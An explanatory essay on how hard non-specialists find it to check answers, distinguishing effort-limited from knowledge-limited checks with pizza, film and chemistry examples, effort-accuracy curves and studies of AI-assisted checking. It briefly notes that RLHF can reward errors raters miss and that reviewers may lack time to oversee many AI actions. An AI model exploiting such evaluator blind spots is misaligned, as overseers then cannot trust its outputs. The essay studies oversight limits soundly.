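# How Much Effort Non-Specialists Need to Check Answers to Simple Factual and Mathematical Questions

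## What checking an answer involves and what it costs

Checking an answer means deciding whether a proposed answer is correct. The answer may come from a person or a machine, and the checker is whoever accepts or rejects it, often the person who asked the question. A teacher marking homework is a checker, and so is a customer going over a restaurant bill. Many checkers know little about the subject. A non-specialist is a checker with ordinary schooling and no training in the question's field. The amount of work a non-specialist has to do varies enormously from question to question, and for some questions no practical amount is enough.

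Chatbots have made deciding whether to check an answer an everyday matter. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 whether they check what AI systems tell them. Of the 890 who gave a usable reply, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how often people check. One respondent who doesn't check said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

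People also check answers as part of training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to imitate the ratings, and the first model then learns to produce answers that score well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method rewards whatever the raters approve of, which is not always what is good. An error that raters regularly miss earns the same reward as a correct answer. Rules in some sectors also require a person to check AI output before anyone uses it. That requirement motivated *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of people checking AI-generated answers against a source document.

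### Three answers to check

Someone checking an AI system's plot summary of a two-hour film needs no knowledge of cinema, only access to the film and time to watch it. Wikipedia's no original research policy uses a similar standard. It lets editors cite a work directly only for plain descriptive statements that "any educated person" with access to the work could verify without specialised knowledge, and one of its own examples is describing the plot of a novel. An editor could therefore cite the film itself for "the detective resigns in the last scene". An interpretation, such as "the resignation stands for postwar guilt", needs a published secondary source. Some descriptive statements take longer to check than others. A checker can verify the detective's resignation in a minute by watching the last scene, but checking "her brother never learns about the letter" takes the whole film, because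 any scene might refute it.

Now take the claim that two 12-inch pizzas give more to eat than one 18-inch pizza. Menus give diameters, so a 12-inch pizza has a radius of 6 inches and an area of π × 6² = 36π square inches. Two of them come to 72π, about 226 square inches. The 18-inch pizza has a radius of 9 inches and an area of 81π, about 254. The claim is false, and the single large pizza is bigger by an eighth. (This assumes equal thickness. It also assumes that nobody is in it for the crust: the mathematician Tamás Görbe, in a reply that Mental Floss reported, noted that the two small pizzas have a third more of it.)

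The problem needs only school arithmetic, but people still get it wrong. Rycroft-Smith and Knight (2019), in *How much for a hole pizza*, call the result perhaps counterintuitive. They recount how Eddie Woo, a mathematics graduate who explains the subject to the public, confused radius with diameter while explaining this problem and ended up with pizzas 32 inches across. *Pizzas*, a consumer-research paper with five laboratory experiments and one field experiment, offers a reason for such mistakes. People save effort by comparing two shapes on whichever dimension stands out, and then adjust too little for the other. A checker who does that here might compare 24 inches of diameter with 18 and accept the claim.

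The last example is an answer to a graduate-level chemistry question about the main product of a reaction and the mechanism that forms it. The AI system names a compound and explains in four paragraphs why it forms. A lay reader can look up every term and still be unable to tell whether a competing reaction would have dominated. Even chemists have trouble outside their specialty. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a collection of explanatory chemistry questions for testing AI systems, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions without seeing the source papers. They averaged 73.3%, while one of them reached 94.1% on questions from his own specialty. The chemists were answering questions rather than checking proposed explanations, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much training a checker would need. They suggest that a general background in chemistry might not be enough.

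### Checking compared with finding

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define verification of a candidate answer as determining whether it is correct. The difficulty of verifying an answer can differ greatly from the difficulty of finding it (the solution difficulty). In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in which checking is easier than, about as hard as, or harder than producing the answer. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

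*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also find one, by proposing candidates and testing them one at a time. The extra work in finding an answer is therefore going through the candidates, and a sudoku has a great many. Conversely, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that if a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can find it can also check a proposed answer, by solving the problem and comparing. This method doesn't work when a question has many correct answers, because the proposer can pick an easy one, while the checker has to judge whatever is proposed, including answers that are only slightly wrong.

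Checking the pizza claim involves no search. The checker calculates two areas, just as someone with only the question would. Checking the film summary takes nearly as much work as writing one, because the checker still has to watch the two-hour film and saves only the writing. Having the answer therefore saves little work for either of the two answers that a non-specialist can check, which is a problem for someone who asked an AI system in order to avoid that work. It would help if the answer came with a certificate, meaning extra material that makes it quicker to check, such as a timestamp for each sentence of the summary.

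A proposed answer does help a checker who half remembers the fact. Psychologists have long distinguished recall, such as remembering a name, from recognition, such as picking it from a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, apply this distinction to language models, which can find "Is Paris the capital of France?" easier than "What is the capital of France?" They add that the difficulty depends heavily on which wrong answers are likely to come up. Rejecting "London" as the capital of France takes a little more knowledge of geography than rejecting "Banana", and a mistaken AI system is much more likely to give an answer like "London".

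### Time, mental effort and money

Verification cost is the time and mental effort that a given checker needs to judge an answer at a stated level of accuracy. The pizza claim takes an engineer a few seconds to check, and somebody who last used π at school a few minutes. Either of them could judge it at a glance, but less accurately.

Time and mental effort often come apart. Checking the film summary takes two hours, most of them easy. The pizza check is over in a minute, but within that minute the checker has to remember a formula, halve the diameters before squaring them and resist an intuition that points the wrong way. (A little thought makes it cheaper. Since π appears on both sides, it is enough to compare 6² + 6² = 72 with 9² = 81.)

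The time needed to check a single fact is hard to predict from the wording of the question. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 story that first ran in The New York Times, describes two errors in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. A man in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got the answer that there were no credible reports of his death. A newspaper headline about the mystery surrounding that death appeared directly beneath the answer, so the check took only as long as reading one line. Another overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum and linked to three pages. One had no opening date, one was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day, and a checker who wanted to be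 sure would have had to find that report.

Checking costs money when someone is paid to do it. Money is the main cost of checking the chemistry answer, because a lay reader can accomplish little alone and a chemist charges for their time. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials in a university course, recommends that a named tutor check the materials before students see them, and that universities count the hours in the tutor's workload. Otherwise, the savings from using AI depend on unpaid work by insecurely employed teachers. Having one person check for everyone also saves time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that in scientific papers, an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If 300 people each check the film summary for themselves,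 they spend 600 hours in total, while one trusted checker would spend two.

Producing answers, meanwhile, has become very cheap. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of generating misinformation with AI and of checking it with an AI agent. With the cheapest models, an article cost about a tenth of a cent to generate and more than 20 cents to check. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the average checking cost. Checking would presumably cost even more with a human fact-checker. In specialist work, *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes settling a mathematical question with the help of language models, and concludes that working this way mostly moves human effort from producing arguments to verifying them. The verification stage took 21 prompts and about twelve and a half hours of timed responses.

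### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

A checker can go wrong in two ways.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Researchers who study AI advice call false acceptance "overreliance" and false rejection "under-reliance." The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. A checker can get a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything, or a false rejection rate of zero by accepting everything, so neither rate means much without the other.

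Overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, does not show the difference. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a checker who accepts all 100 without reading them scores 90%. A more careful checker might reject 8 of the 10 wrong answers but also mistakenly reject 9 of the 90 right ones. That makes 81 correct acceptances and 8 correct rejections, a score of 89%. The careful checker scores one point lower despite accepting only two wrong answers instead of ten.

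The reason is in the formula. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, then

accuracy = (1 − *w*) × (1 − false rejection rate) + *w* × (1 − false acceptance rate).

When *w* is 0.1, the checker's performance on wrong answers counts for only a tenth of the accuracy score. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of the best do-nothing strategy, here 0.9, so a checker must be more than 90% accurate to count as useful. The correction rightly gives the accept-everything checker a zero, but it gives the careful checker slightly less than zero. This seems wrong, and it happens because accuracy treats both errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. A false rejection usually wastes the time it takes to find the answer again, while a false acceptance can lead to anything from overpaying for a pizza to taking the wrong dose of medicine. Compared with accepting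 everything, the careful checker prevents 8 false acceptances but adds 9 false rejections, so it reduces total harm if a false acceptance is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a false rejection.

The same arithmetic applies to results about AI systems as checkers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models attempted difficult mathematics problems and then judged the steps of their own solutions. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right, which the paper offers as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would judge correctly exactly the share it had got right, so the result shows that the models did better than that, but not how many wrong steps they let through.

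Nine right answers in ten is a realistic figure. At The New York Times's request, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through Google's search page. It found the AI Overviews accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that the test set contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about three points of the same result on a version of the test that Google had cleaned up. Oumi's reply addresses the first objection better than the second, and the share of wrong answers in ordinary searches could be higher or lower.

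A user who believed every overview in February would have been right on 91% of the test questions. The user could check the links to catch the mistakes, but only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully backed by the pages they cited. A user who accepted an overview only when its sources supported every claim would have rejected more than half of the correct ones.

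## Checks limited by effort and checks limited by knowledge

Someone who spends an afternoon checking the film summary can correctly judge nearly every sentence, but a lay reader who spends the same time on the chemistry answer will probably be about as unsure as before.

The film summary calls for an effort-limited check, which a non-specialist can do reliably given enough time and care. The chemistry answer calls for a knowledge-limited check, on which a non-specialist stays unreliable at any practical amount of effort. The definitions don't specify how accurate a reliable checker must be, such as 90% of judgments correct, and somebody checking a dose of medicine would want higher accuracy than somebody checking a pizza. They also don't set the upper limit on practical effort, which might be five minutes for a casual user and a week for a newspaper. They apply to kinds of checks rather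 than single answers, since anyone can be right about one answer by luck, and they allow the checker to look things up.

### Accuracy as a curve

An invented curve makes the difference more exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. If *e* is the effort in seconds of attentive work, then

accuracy(*e*) = *g* + (*c* − *g*)(1 − exp(−*e*/τ)).

Here *g* is the guessing rate, the accuracy of a checker who makes no effort at all. It is 0.5 if half the proposed answers are right and the checker tosses a coin. The accuracy ceiling, *c*, is the highest accuracy this checker can reach on this kind of check, however much effort they make. The effort scale, τ (tau), sets how quickly accuracy rises towards *c*. After τ seconds, accuracy has risen 63% of the way from *g* to *c*, and every further τ seconds closes 63% of the remaining gap.

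Take *g* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.98, and suppose the checker has to be right 90% of the time. Solving for the effort gives

*e* = τ × ln((0.98 − 0.5)/(0.98 − 0.9)) = τ × ln 6 ≈ 1.79τ.

To reach 90%, the checker needs about 108 seconds when τ = 60 seconds and about 430 seconds, or a little over seven minutes, when τ = 240 seconds. Both checks are limited by effort. If the ceiling is 0.60, the curve never reaches 90%.

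| Effort | *c* = 0.98, τ = 60 s | *c* = 0.98, τ = 240 s | *c* = 0.60, τ = 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 80% | 61% | 56% |
| 2 minutes | 92% | 69% | 59% |
| 5 minutes | 98% | 84% | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 94% | 60% |

After one minute, the slow checker with the high ceiling is at 61% and the checker with the low ceiling is at 56%, so one could easily be mistaken for the other in a one-minute test. Telling them apart requires measurements at several levels of effort, including some long checks.

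The curve simplifies how people check answers. It always rises, but real checkers get tired, which can make them less accurate. It also starts at the guessing rate, but people who only glance at the pizza claim may well do worse than chance, because the obvious comparison of diameters suggests the wrong answer.

People who spend similar amounts of time on a check can still differ quite a lot in accuracy. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, a think-aloud study of 16 students, those with high mathematical ability scored significantly higher on texts containing logical errors than those with average ability. The difference in time was not statistically significant, but with so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

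### What makes an answer demonstrable

Social psychologists drew a similar line decades ago, when they were studying how groups solve problems. Patrick Laughlin separated intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental tasks, such as jury verdicts, where the group can only try to reach a consensus. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, restate the four conditions that Laughlin and a colleague set for a demonstrable answer:

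1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for getting the answer.
2. The group has enough information to deduce the answer with that system.
3. At least one member knows the correct answer and has the ability and motivation to demonstrate it.
4. The other members can recognise a correct answer when someone presents it.

Agreeing on a system and recognising a correct answer both depend on what the checkers know. Demonstrating the answer takes time and depends on the ability and motivation of the person who has it. Checkers also need enough information, and if nobody has the necessary facts, neither a specialist nor a patient layperson can deduce the answer.

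The pizza claim meets all four conditions. Everybody accepts the formula for the area of a circle, the menu gives the diameters, anyone who cares enough can do the short calculation, and the other diners can follow it. A chemist could demonstrate the chemistry answer to another chemist in much the same way. That demonstration wouldn't help a lay reader, who doesn't share the chemists' system and couldn't tell a sound step from an unsound one.

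Laughlin's conditions mention the motivation of the person with the answer, but listeners have motives too. In *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, Niccum (2022) reports the business researcher Nate Meikle's remark that a group member may care more about pleasing the boss than about being right. Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a continuum that depends on the members' abilities and motivation as well as on the task, and note that few tasks fully meet all the conditions.

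*The more the merrier?*, a study of group size, uses a simpler test. A problem has high demonstrability if people who failed to solve it are still likely to recognise a correct solution. On such problems, which include algebra, one member with the right answer is usually enough to convince the whole group, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". On questions of vocabulary and general knowledge, according to Levine and Smith, two members usually need to propose the right answer. This is probably because someone who calculates two areas can show the working, while someone who remembers that the Bob Marley museum opened in 1986 can only be backed up by another person who remembers the same thing. If the group has a search engine, one member might be enough, since that person could show the others a source.

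Fok and Weld treat demonstrability and verification as the same idea. The two are close, but Laughlin's conditions assume that somebody knows the correct answer. A person reading a chatbot's reply cannot be sure that the chatbot does, and so has to recognise wrong answers as well as right ones, even when the wrong ones come with a fluent explanation.

### An experiment with both kinds of question

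*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. The experiment's two tasks fit the distinction well. It used a design called "sandwiching", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without specialist help, and specialists judge the results only at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified this last step by using multiple-choice questions with known answers.

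One set of questions came from MMLU, a test that draws on practice exams for school, university and professional students and covers subjects most people have never studied, including law and sociology. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test about texts of around 5,000 words. Any college-educated reader of English should be able to answer the QuALITY questions after reading the text, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had only five minutes. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and then 100 others without it. When they worked alone, they had no web search or other outside help.

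| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Reference figure | 90.0% (estimate for specialists) | 93.5% (people with no time limit) |

Bowman and colleagues would have needed different participants to do much better on MMLU, but on QuALITY, ordinary readers in earlier work had already reached 93.5% just by having time to read.

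The table leaves out one participant per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two because each did far better alone than the other four and also beat the model, which breaks the design. The MMLU participant scored 84% and seemed to be unusually good at trivia, while the QuALITY participant scored 89% and seemed to be a speed-reader, though the researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating. On the curve, the trivia expert had a higher *c* and the speed-reader a shorter τ. Excluding them was reasonable for the study's purpose, but it probably makes the assistant look more helpful than it would be to a mixed group.

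The assistant, a 2022 model far weaker than current ones, raised people's accuracy by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but doubled from 6 to 12 on MMLU. The gap narrowed on QuALITY partly because some people had been too unsure of themselves when working alone, but they could also check the assistant well by asking for a quotation and looking for it in the story.

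MMLU participants had no reference to look answers up in, so they cross-examined the assistant. They asked about each option in a separate conversation and looked for contradictions. This catches errors that vary between conversations, but not errors that the assistant repeats. One participant had a question about a 1939 experiment on leadership styles and asked, in separate conversations, whether particular styles had produced the most work. In one conversation the assistant wrongly ruled out authoritarian leadership, and in another it named democratic leadership as the most productive. The participant chose "democratic", which was wrong.

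These participants were answering questions, not judging proposed answers, so their scores are only indirect evidence about checking. The MMLU result has another weakness as evidence of a low ceiling. The four people scored 57% from memory, and they might have done much better with a search engine.

### Half an hour with the web

GPQA removes that weakness. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, when the set was validated, highly skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web. People with or working towards PhDs in the relevant fields got 65%. The non-experts' score was nine points above the 25% expected from blind guessing.

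This is the clearest case here of capable people doing badly despite having time and resources. (The figure is for GPQA as a whole. A well-known subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps only questions that most of the non-experts got wrong, so a low non-expert score there would partly reflect that selection.) But a single average can't show where a curve levels off. If the non-experts' true ceiling were as high as the specialists' 65%, an effort scale of about two hours would also put them at 34% after 30 minutes, and they would reach 60% after about four hours. Few people will spend four hours on a multiple-choice question, so for most purposes the check is knowledge-limited either way. For a medical decision, four hours of checking might be well worth it, and it would matter a great deal which curve was correct.

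### Cases near the line

Suppose the two-hour film exists only in Hungarian, which the checker doesn't know. The checker can see the detective hand over a badge, but checking that "her brother never learns about the letter" requires understanding the dialogue, and watching the film five times won't help. So the check is knowledge-limited for this checker, even though any Hungarian speaker could do it without specialist knowledge. Subtitles would make it effort-limited again, but the checker couldn't tell whether they were right, so translation mistakes would limit the checker's accuracy. Whether a check is limited by effort or by knowledge therefore depends on the checker and the available tools, as well as on the question.

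A checker can also look up a fact without understanding it. Someone who doesn't know what spin is can still confirm in an encyclopedia that the Higgs boson has spin 0. That check is limited by effort as long as the chatbot's wording matches the encyclopedia's. If the chatbot instead calls the Higgs a scalar particle, a lay checker may reject the correct answer because they don't know that "scalar" means spin 0.

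A reader can find a claim in a source without knowing whether it is true. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, a study of AI-written research reports, separate "supported by a text" from "supported by scientific consensus", because a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The difference hardly matters for the spin of the Higgs boson, but it matters a lot for the effect of a diet, where a non-specialist can thoroughly check whether a source supports the claim but can hardly begin to check whether the scientific consensus does.

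The checker also gets no warning about what is missing. *VArify* (2026) describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, and sorts information by whether the tool retrieved it and whether the user already knew it. If the tool misses something the user knows, the user can notice the gap and investigate. If it retrieves something unfamiliar, the user can open the source. But the user gets no visible cue about relevant information that the tool misses and the user has never heard of. Someone who stops a film halfway knows that the check is incomplete, but a lay reader who has never heard of the competing reaction may think the chemistry check is finished.

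A layperson could study chemistry for a year, and that effort might well raise the ceiling. But by the end of the year this person would no longer be a non-specialist, so under the definitions, the studying can count as a change of checker rather than a very long check. This works less well for someone who spends two minutes relearning the area of a circle to check the pizza claim, because that person has also studied but is still not a specialist.

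A year might not be enough, either. In a pilot for their study, Huang and colleagues found that people with PhD-level training in one branch of language-model research often took longer and made more errors when checking reports on a neighbouring branch.

### Does enough effort remove every limit?

The year of study raises the general objection that every specialist was once a layperson, so anyone could learn to check anything with enough effort, and all limits are therefore limits of effort. This is mostly right about what is possible in principle. Some people may never master some subjects, but a great many could become adequate chemists if they had to.

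The distinction is about practical effort, which is why the definition of a knowledge-limited check contains the word "practical". The two kinds of check differ both in how much effort they need and in how accuracy responds to more of it. A few more minutes on an effort-limited check noticeably improves accuracy, but in the example with a ceiling of 0.60, going from five minutes to an hour adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. A manager who responds to bad checking by allowing more time will fix effort-limited checks but waste money on knowledge-limited ones, which need training, a specialist or better evidence.

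Whether it is practical to learn enough to check an answer also depends on how many answers there are to check. A year of full-time study takes around 2,000 hours, which is far too long to spend on judging one answer about a chemical reaction. Spread over 10,000 such answers, it comes to 12 minutes each. A chemical company can therefore treat the missing knowledge as an ordinary training expense, even though the same gap can keep a curious reader from checking an answer at all.

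A drawback of this reply is that the line between effort-limited and knowledge-limited checks shifts with the limit on effort. Calling a check "knowledge-limited" is therefore not very informative unless we also name the checker, the required accuracy and that limit.

### Expensive checks and other hard ones

An answer can be hard to check for reasons other than lack of knowledge. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) distinguishes easy checks, such as clicking a link to see whether the page exists, from checks that are hard or need a lot of resources. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to establish even when the goal is clear. A request for a "better" summary has an unclear goal. A request for a summary with no false statements has a clear goal, but checking whether the summary meets it may take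 two hours.

Other answers are hard to check only for now. For example, nobody can check a sales forecast for next June until the month is over, when anyone can. In other cases, the available evidence fits several answers. Levine and Smith describe an experiment in which groups guess a rule from playing cards. A group that has seen only the four of diamonds cannot know whether the rule is "diamonds" or "fours". Seeing another card might settle it, but thinking longer or asking a specialist won't.

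Laborious checks differ from all of these because money, extra people and automation can make them easier without anyone having to learn a new subject or agree on a goal. Tasks whose results are merely laborious to check are therefore likely to be easier to hand over to AI systems than tasks whose results are hard to check for other reasons.

An AI system may take more actions than people have time to judge, even if a person could judge any one of them given long enough. This problem will probably come up more often than the one discussions of scalable oversight often describe, in which an AI system's actions are too subtle for any human to judge. If an AI system submitted 10,000 changes to a company's software every month, and a reviewer needed 20 minutes to judge each one properly, the reviews would take about 3,300 hours a month, or the work of 21 full-time reviewers. A team of three would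 have less than three minutes for each change. On the curve with *c* = 0.98 and τ = 240 seconds, accuracy is nearly 98% at 20 minutes and about 75% at three minutes.

Reviewers who are short of time can be unreliable even on changes they understand well. It is then useful to ask how accurate a review can be for a given amount of human time. Delay matters separately from the total time spent. If the system has to wait for approval before it continues, a thorough review that arrives tomorrow may be of little use, even when there are enough reviewers. And if one check would use up all the available reviewing time, it makes no practical difference whether the reviewers could have done it in principle.

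### Specialists checking their own field

Huang and colleagues found that specialist knowledge does not guarantee accuracy in checking long AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote research questions on subjects in which they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The students could search the literature, and their full pay depended on passing a hidden test. A quarter of the claims they judged were test items with known answers, some correct and the rest altered by the researchers to introduce an error.

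The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 test items correctly. Because 120 of the items contained planted errors, a checker who rejected everything would have scored 84%. If the score counts each claim only as supported or unsupported, the specialists must have accepted between 28% and 47% of the false claims, depending on how well they did on the true ones.

The workload explains at least some of this. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. Even at an hour each, 200 claims would fill five working weeks. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report to keep the job manageable, because people in their pilot concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse.

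The same specialists later exceeded the 60% that Huang and colleagues describe as a ceiling, so it isn't an accuracy ceiling in the sense of the curve. In three further rounds, they saw verdicts and supporting reasons from AI systems and could revise their own judgments. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. They evidently had the knowledge to recognise many right answers that they hadn't reached alone.

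The extra rounds gave them more time as well as more evidence, and no comparison group looked again without AI help, so the design can't fully separate the effects of the two. A breakdown of individual claims helps a little. When the specialist had been wrong and the AI system right, the specialist switched to the right answer in four cases out of five. When the specialist had been right and the system wrong, the specialist kept the right answer in about five cases out of six. Both had been wrong on 11% of the claims, and the second look corrected none of them. However, an AI system that agrees with a mistake may also discourage people from searching further.

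## How the cost of checking grows with the difficulty of the question

The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study struggled partly because each report could contain hundreds of claims. But a question can get much harder to answer without getting much harder to check. "Carthorse" is an anagram of "orchestra". A solver who tried every arrangement of those nine letters could go through 181,440 of them, while a checker only has to cross off nine letters and look the word up in a dictionary. For a word of five different letters, the solver has 120 arrangements to try and the checker has five letters to cross off. Going from five letters to nine multiplies the solver's work by about 1,500 and doesn't even double the checker's. (Real solvers do better than this, because they don't waste time on "rrthcsoae".)

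### Four patterns of growth

As questions get harder, the effort needed to check an answer can stay constant, or it can grow with the length of the answer, the length of the source or the work of solving the problem. A check that takes more effort has a longer τ on the effort–accuracy curve.

| Cost of checking | Example | Work to check | Work to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Title of a half-remembered song | Look it up and listen | A minute, or years |
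| Grows with the answer | Nine-letter anagram | Cross off 9 letters | Up to 181,440 arrangements |
| Grows with the source | Summary of a two-hour film | Two hours | Two hours, plus the writing |
| Same as solving | Largest of 50 numbers | 49 comparisons | 49 comparisons |

A check that needs one lookup takes about the same effort however long the answer took to find. Wei gives a similar example from BrowseComp, a set of questions for AI systems that search the web. Finding an answer often means going through hundreds of websites, but a checker can search directly for whether a proposed answer meets the conditions in the question, which takes about one lookup per condition. These lookups don't rule out other answers. If the question asks for a village and two villages meet every condition, the checker may accept the wrong one.

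Checking a long addition takes one step per digit, just as checking an anagram takes one step per letter, but doubling the length of the addition doubles the work of both solving and checking it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a theoretical model of work done with AI. In this model, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task wherever a person must review the output, even for something as routine as a standard report. Human effort stays roughly constant only if the work is routine and software can check the output automatically, as with many bug fixes. For novel work, automatic checks reduce human effort, but it still grows in proportion to the size of the task because a person has to specify what is wanted.

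The effort needed to check a plot summary usually depends more on the length of the source than on the length of the summary. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked readers of 67 novels to write pairs of claims about them, one true and one false. The novels averaged 98,587 words, which takes about six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. For 121 of the pairs, readers recorded how much of the book a checker would need. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of these pairs and a single longer passage for 39.7%, but the remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. A page reference would therefore save a checker a lot of reading for about half of the pairs and very little for the rest.

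Checking claims about a book takes time even for people who have already read it. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), people checked AI-written summaries of novels they had already read for pleasure. Each person judged five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours on average. With around 24 claims per summary, that is between five and six minutes per claim, including the time spent quoting evidence and writing comments. Someone who only wanted a verdict would be faster. The total time is roughly the time to read the book plus a fixed time per claim. Some claims, such as those about an author's style, had no convenient passage to quote, and one reader remarked that for these "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

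In the last pattern, having a proposed answer helps the checker least. To confirm that 918 is the largest of 50 numbers, the checker has to compare it with the other 49, which is as much work as finding the largest number from scratch. Similarly, to confirm that a 14-step route is the shortest one through a maze, the checker can easily count the steps but must still rule out every shorter route, and the proposed route helps little with that. Claims that use words like "largest", "shortest" or "only" may therefore take a lot of work to check.

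Someone who checks an answer by solving the problem again can also make a mistake and reject a correct answer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) examined language models as checkers and found that they accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, with no consistent change in how often they caught wrong ones. The models often worked out their own answer for comparison. On hard problems this answer was more often wrong, so they rejected correct solutions that disagreed with it. This kind of mistake appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard set.

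### Certificates

A certificate can slow the growth in checking effort as questions get harder. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze, where an AI system says whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without a certificate, a person has to solve the maze or trust the system blindly. If the system highlights a path as a certificate, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The effort then grows with the length of the path, however many dead ends the maze has.

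They compare this with NP-complete problems, a class of yes-or-no problems in computer science. A computer can check a proposed solution to one of these in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but no known method reliably finds solutions that quickly. One example is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign three colours to 20 countries. Checking a finished colouring only requires comparing each pair of neighbours, and a flat map of 20 countries, each in one piece, has at most 54 such pairs.

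A computer can solve a maze with a search that visits each square at most once, so mazes are not NP-complete. The comparison better fits a person solving one with a pencil, because people lose their place and try the same dead end twice.

Fok and Weld generalize from the maze to the thesis that an explanation improves someone's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI system's answer. Explanations are often meant to show how the system reached its answer instead. Suppose a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. A reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. Suppose another system labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may be what produced the label, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, which a person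 would learn only by reading the rest. A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation. A person who notices that the explanation is bad may reject the answer, or may have to solve the problem from scratch to check it.

If people can verify answers cheaply, even a poor adviser is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI system that identifies only 10% of images correctly but gives explanations that reveal perfectly whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts the right answers and handles the rest unaided, which gives

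0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

Someone who is 50% accurate alone becomes 55% accurate. The example assumes that verification never fails and ignores the effort it takes. If each explanation took a minute to check, the first person would spend 100 minutes on 100 images to get two more correct answers.

Fok and Weld sort earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed verification and whether the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. Their table has 29 entries, each pairing a study with a task. They judge that the explanations did not allow verification in 24 entries, including predictions of reoffending, income and apartment prices. Only three of these show a joint advantage, and in those three people also gained it from the system's answers and confidence scores without any explanation. All five entries with explanations that allowed verification show the advantage.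 They cover trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes and two kinds of multiple-choice test.

This perfect split is weaker evidence than it appears, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, and the table does not measure how fast or how accurately anyone could verify an answer. Questions about long documents appear on both sides. The explanations that failed were fixed text, while the ones that worked came from a system people could question. Interaction may have made verification possible, as the thesis requires, or it may have helped in some other way. The tasks also differ in more than verifiability, since a maze has a definite answer but nobody can be sure from a defendant's record whether that person will reoffend.

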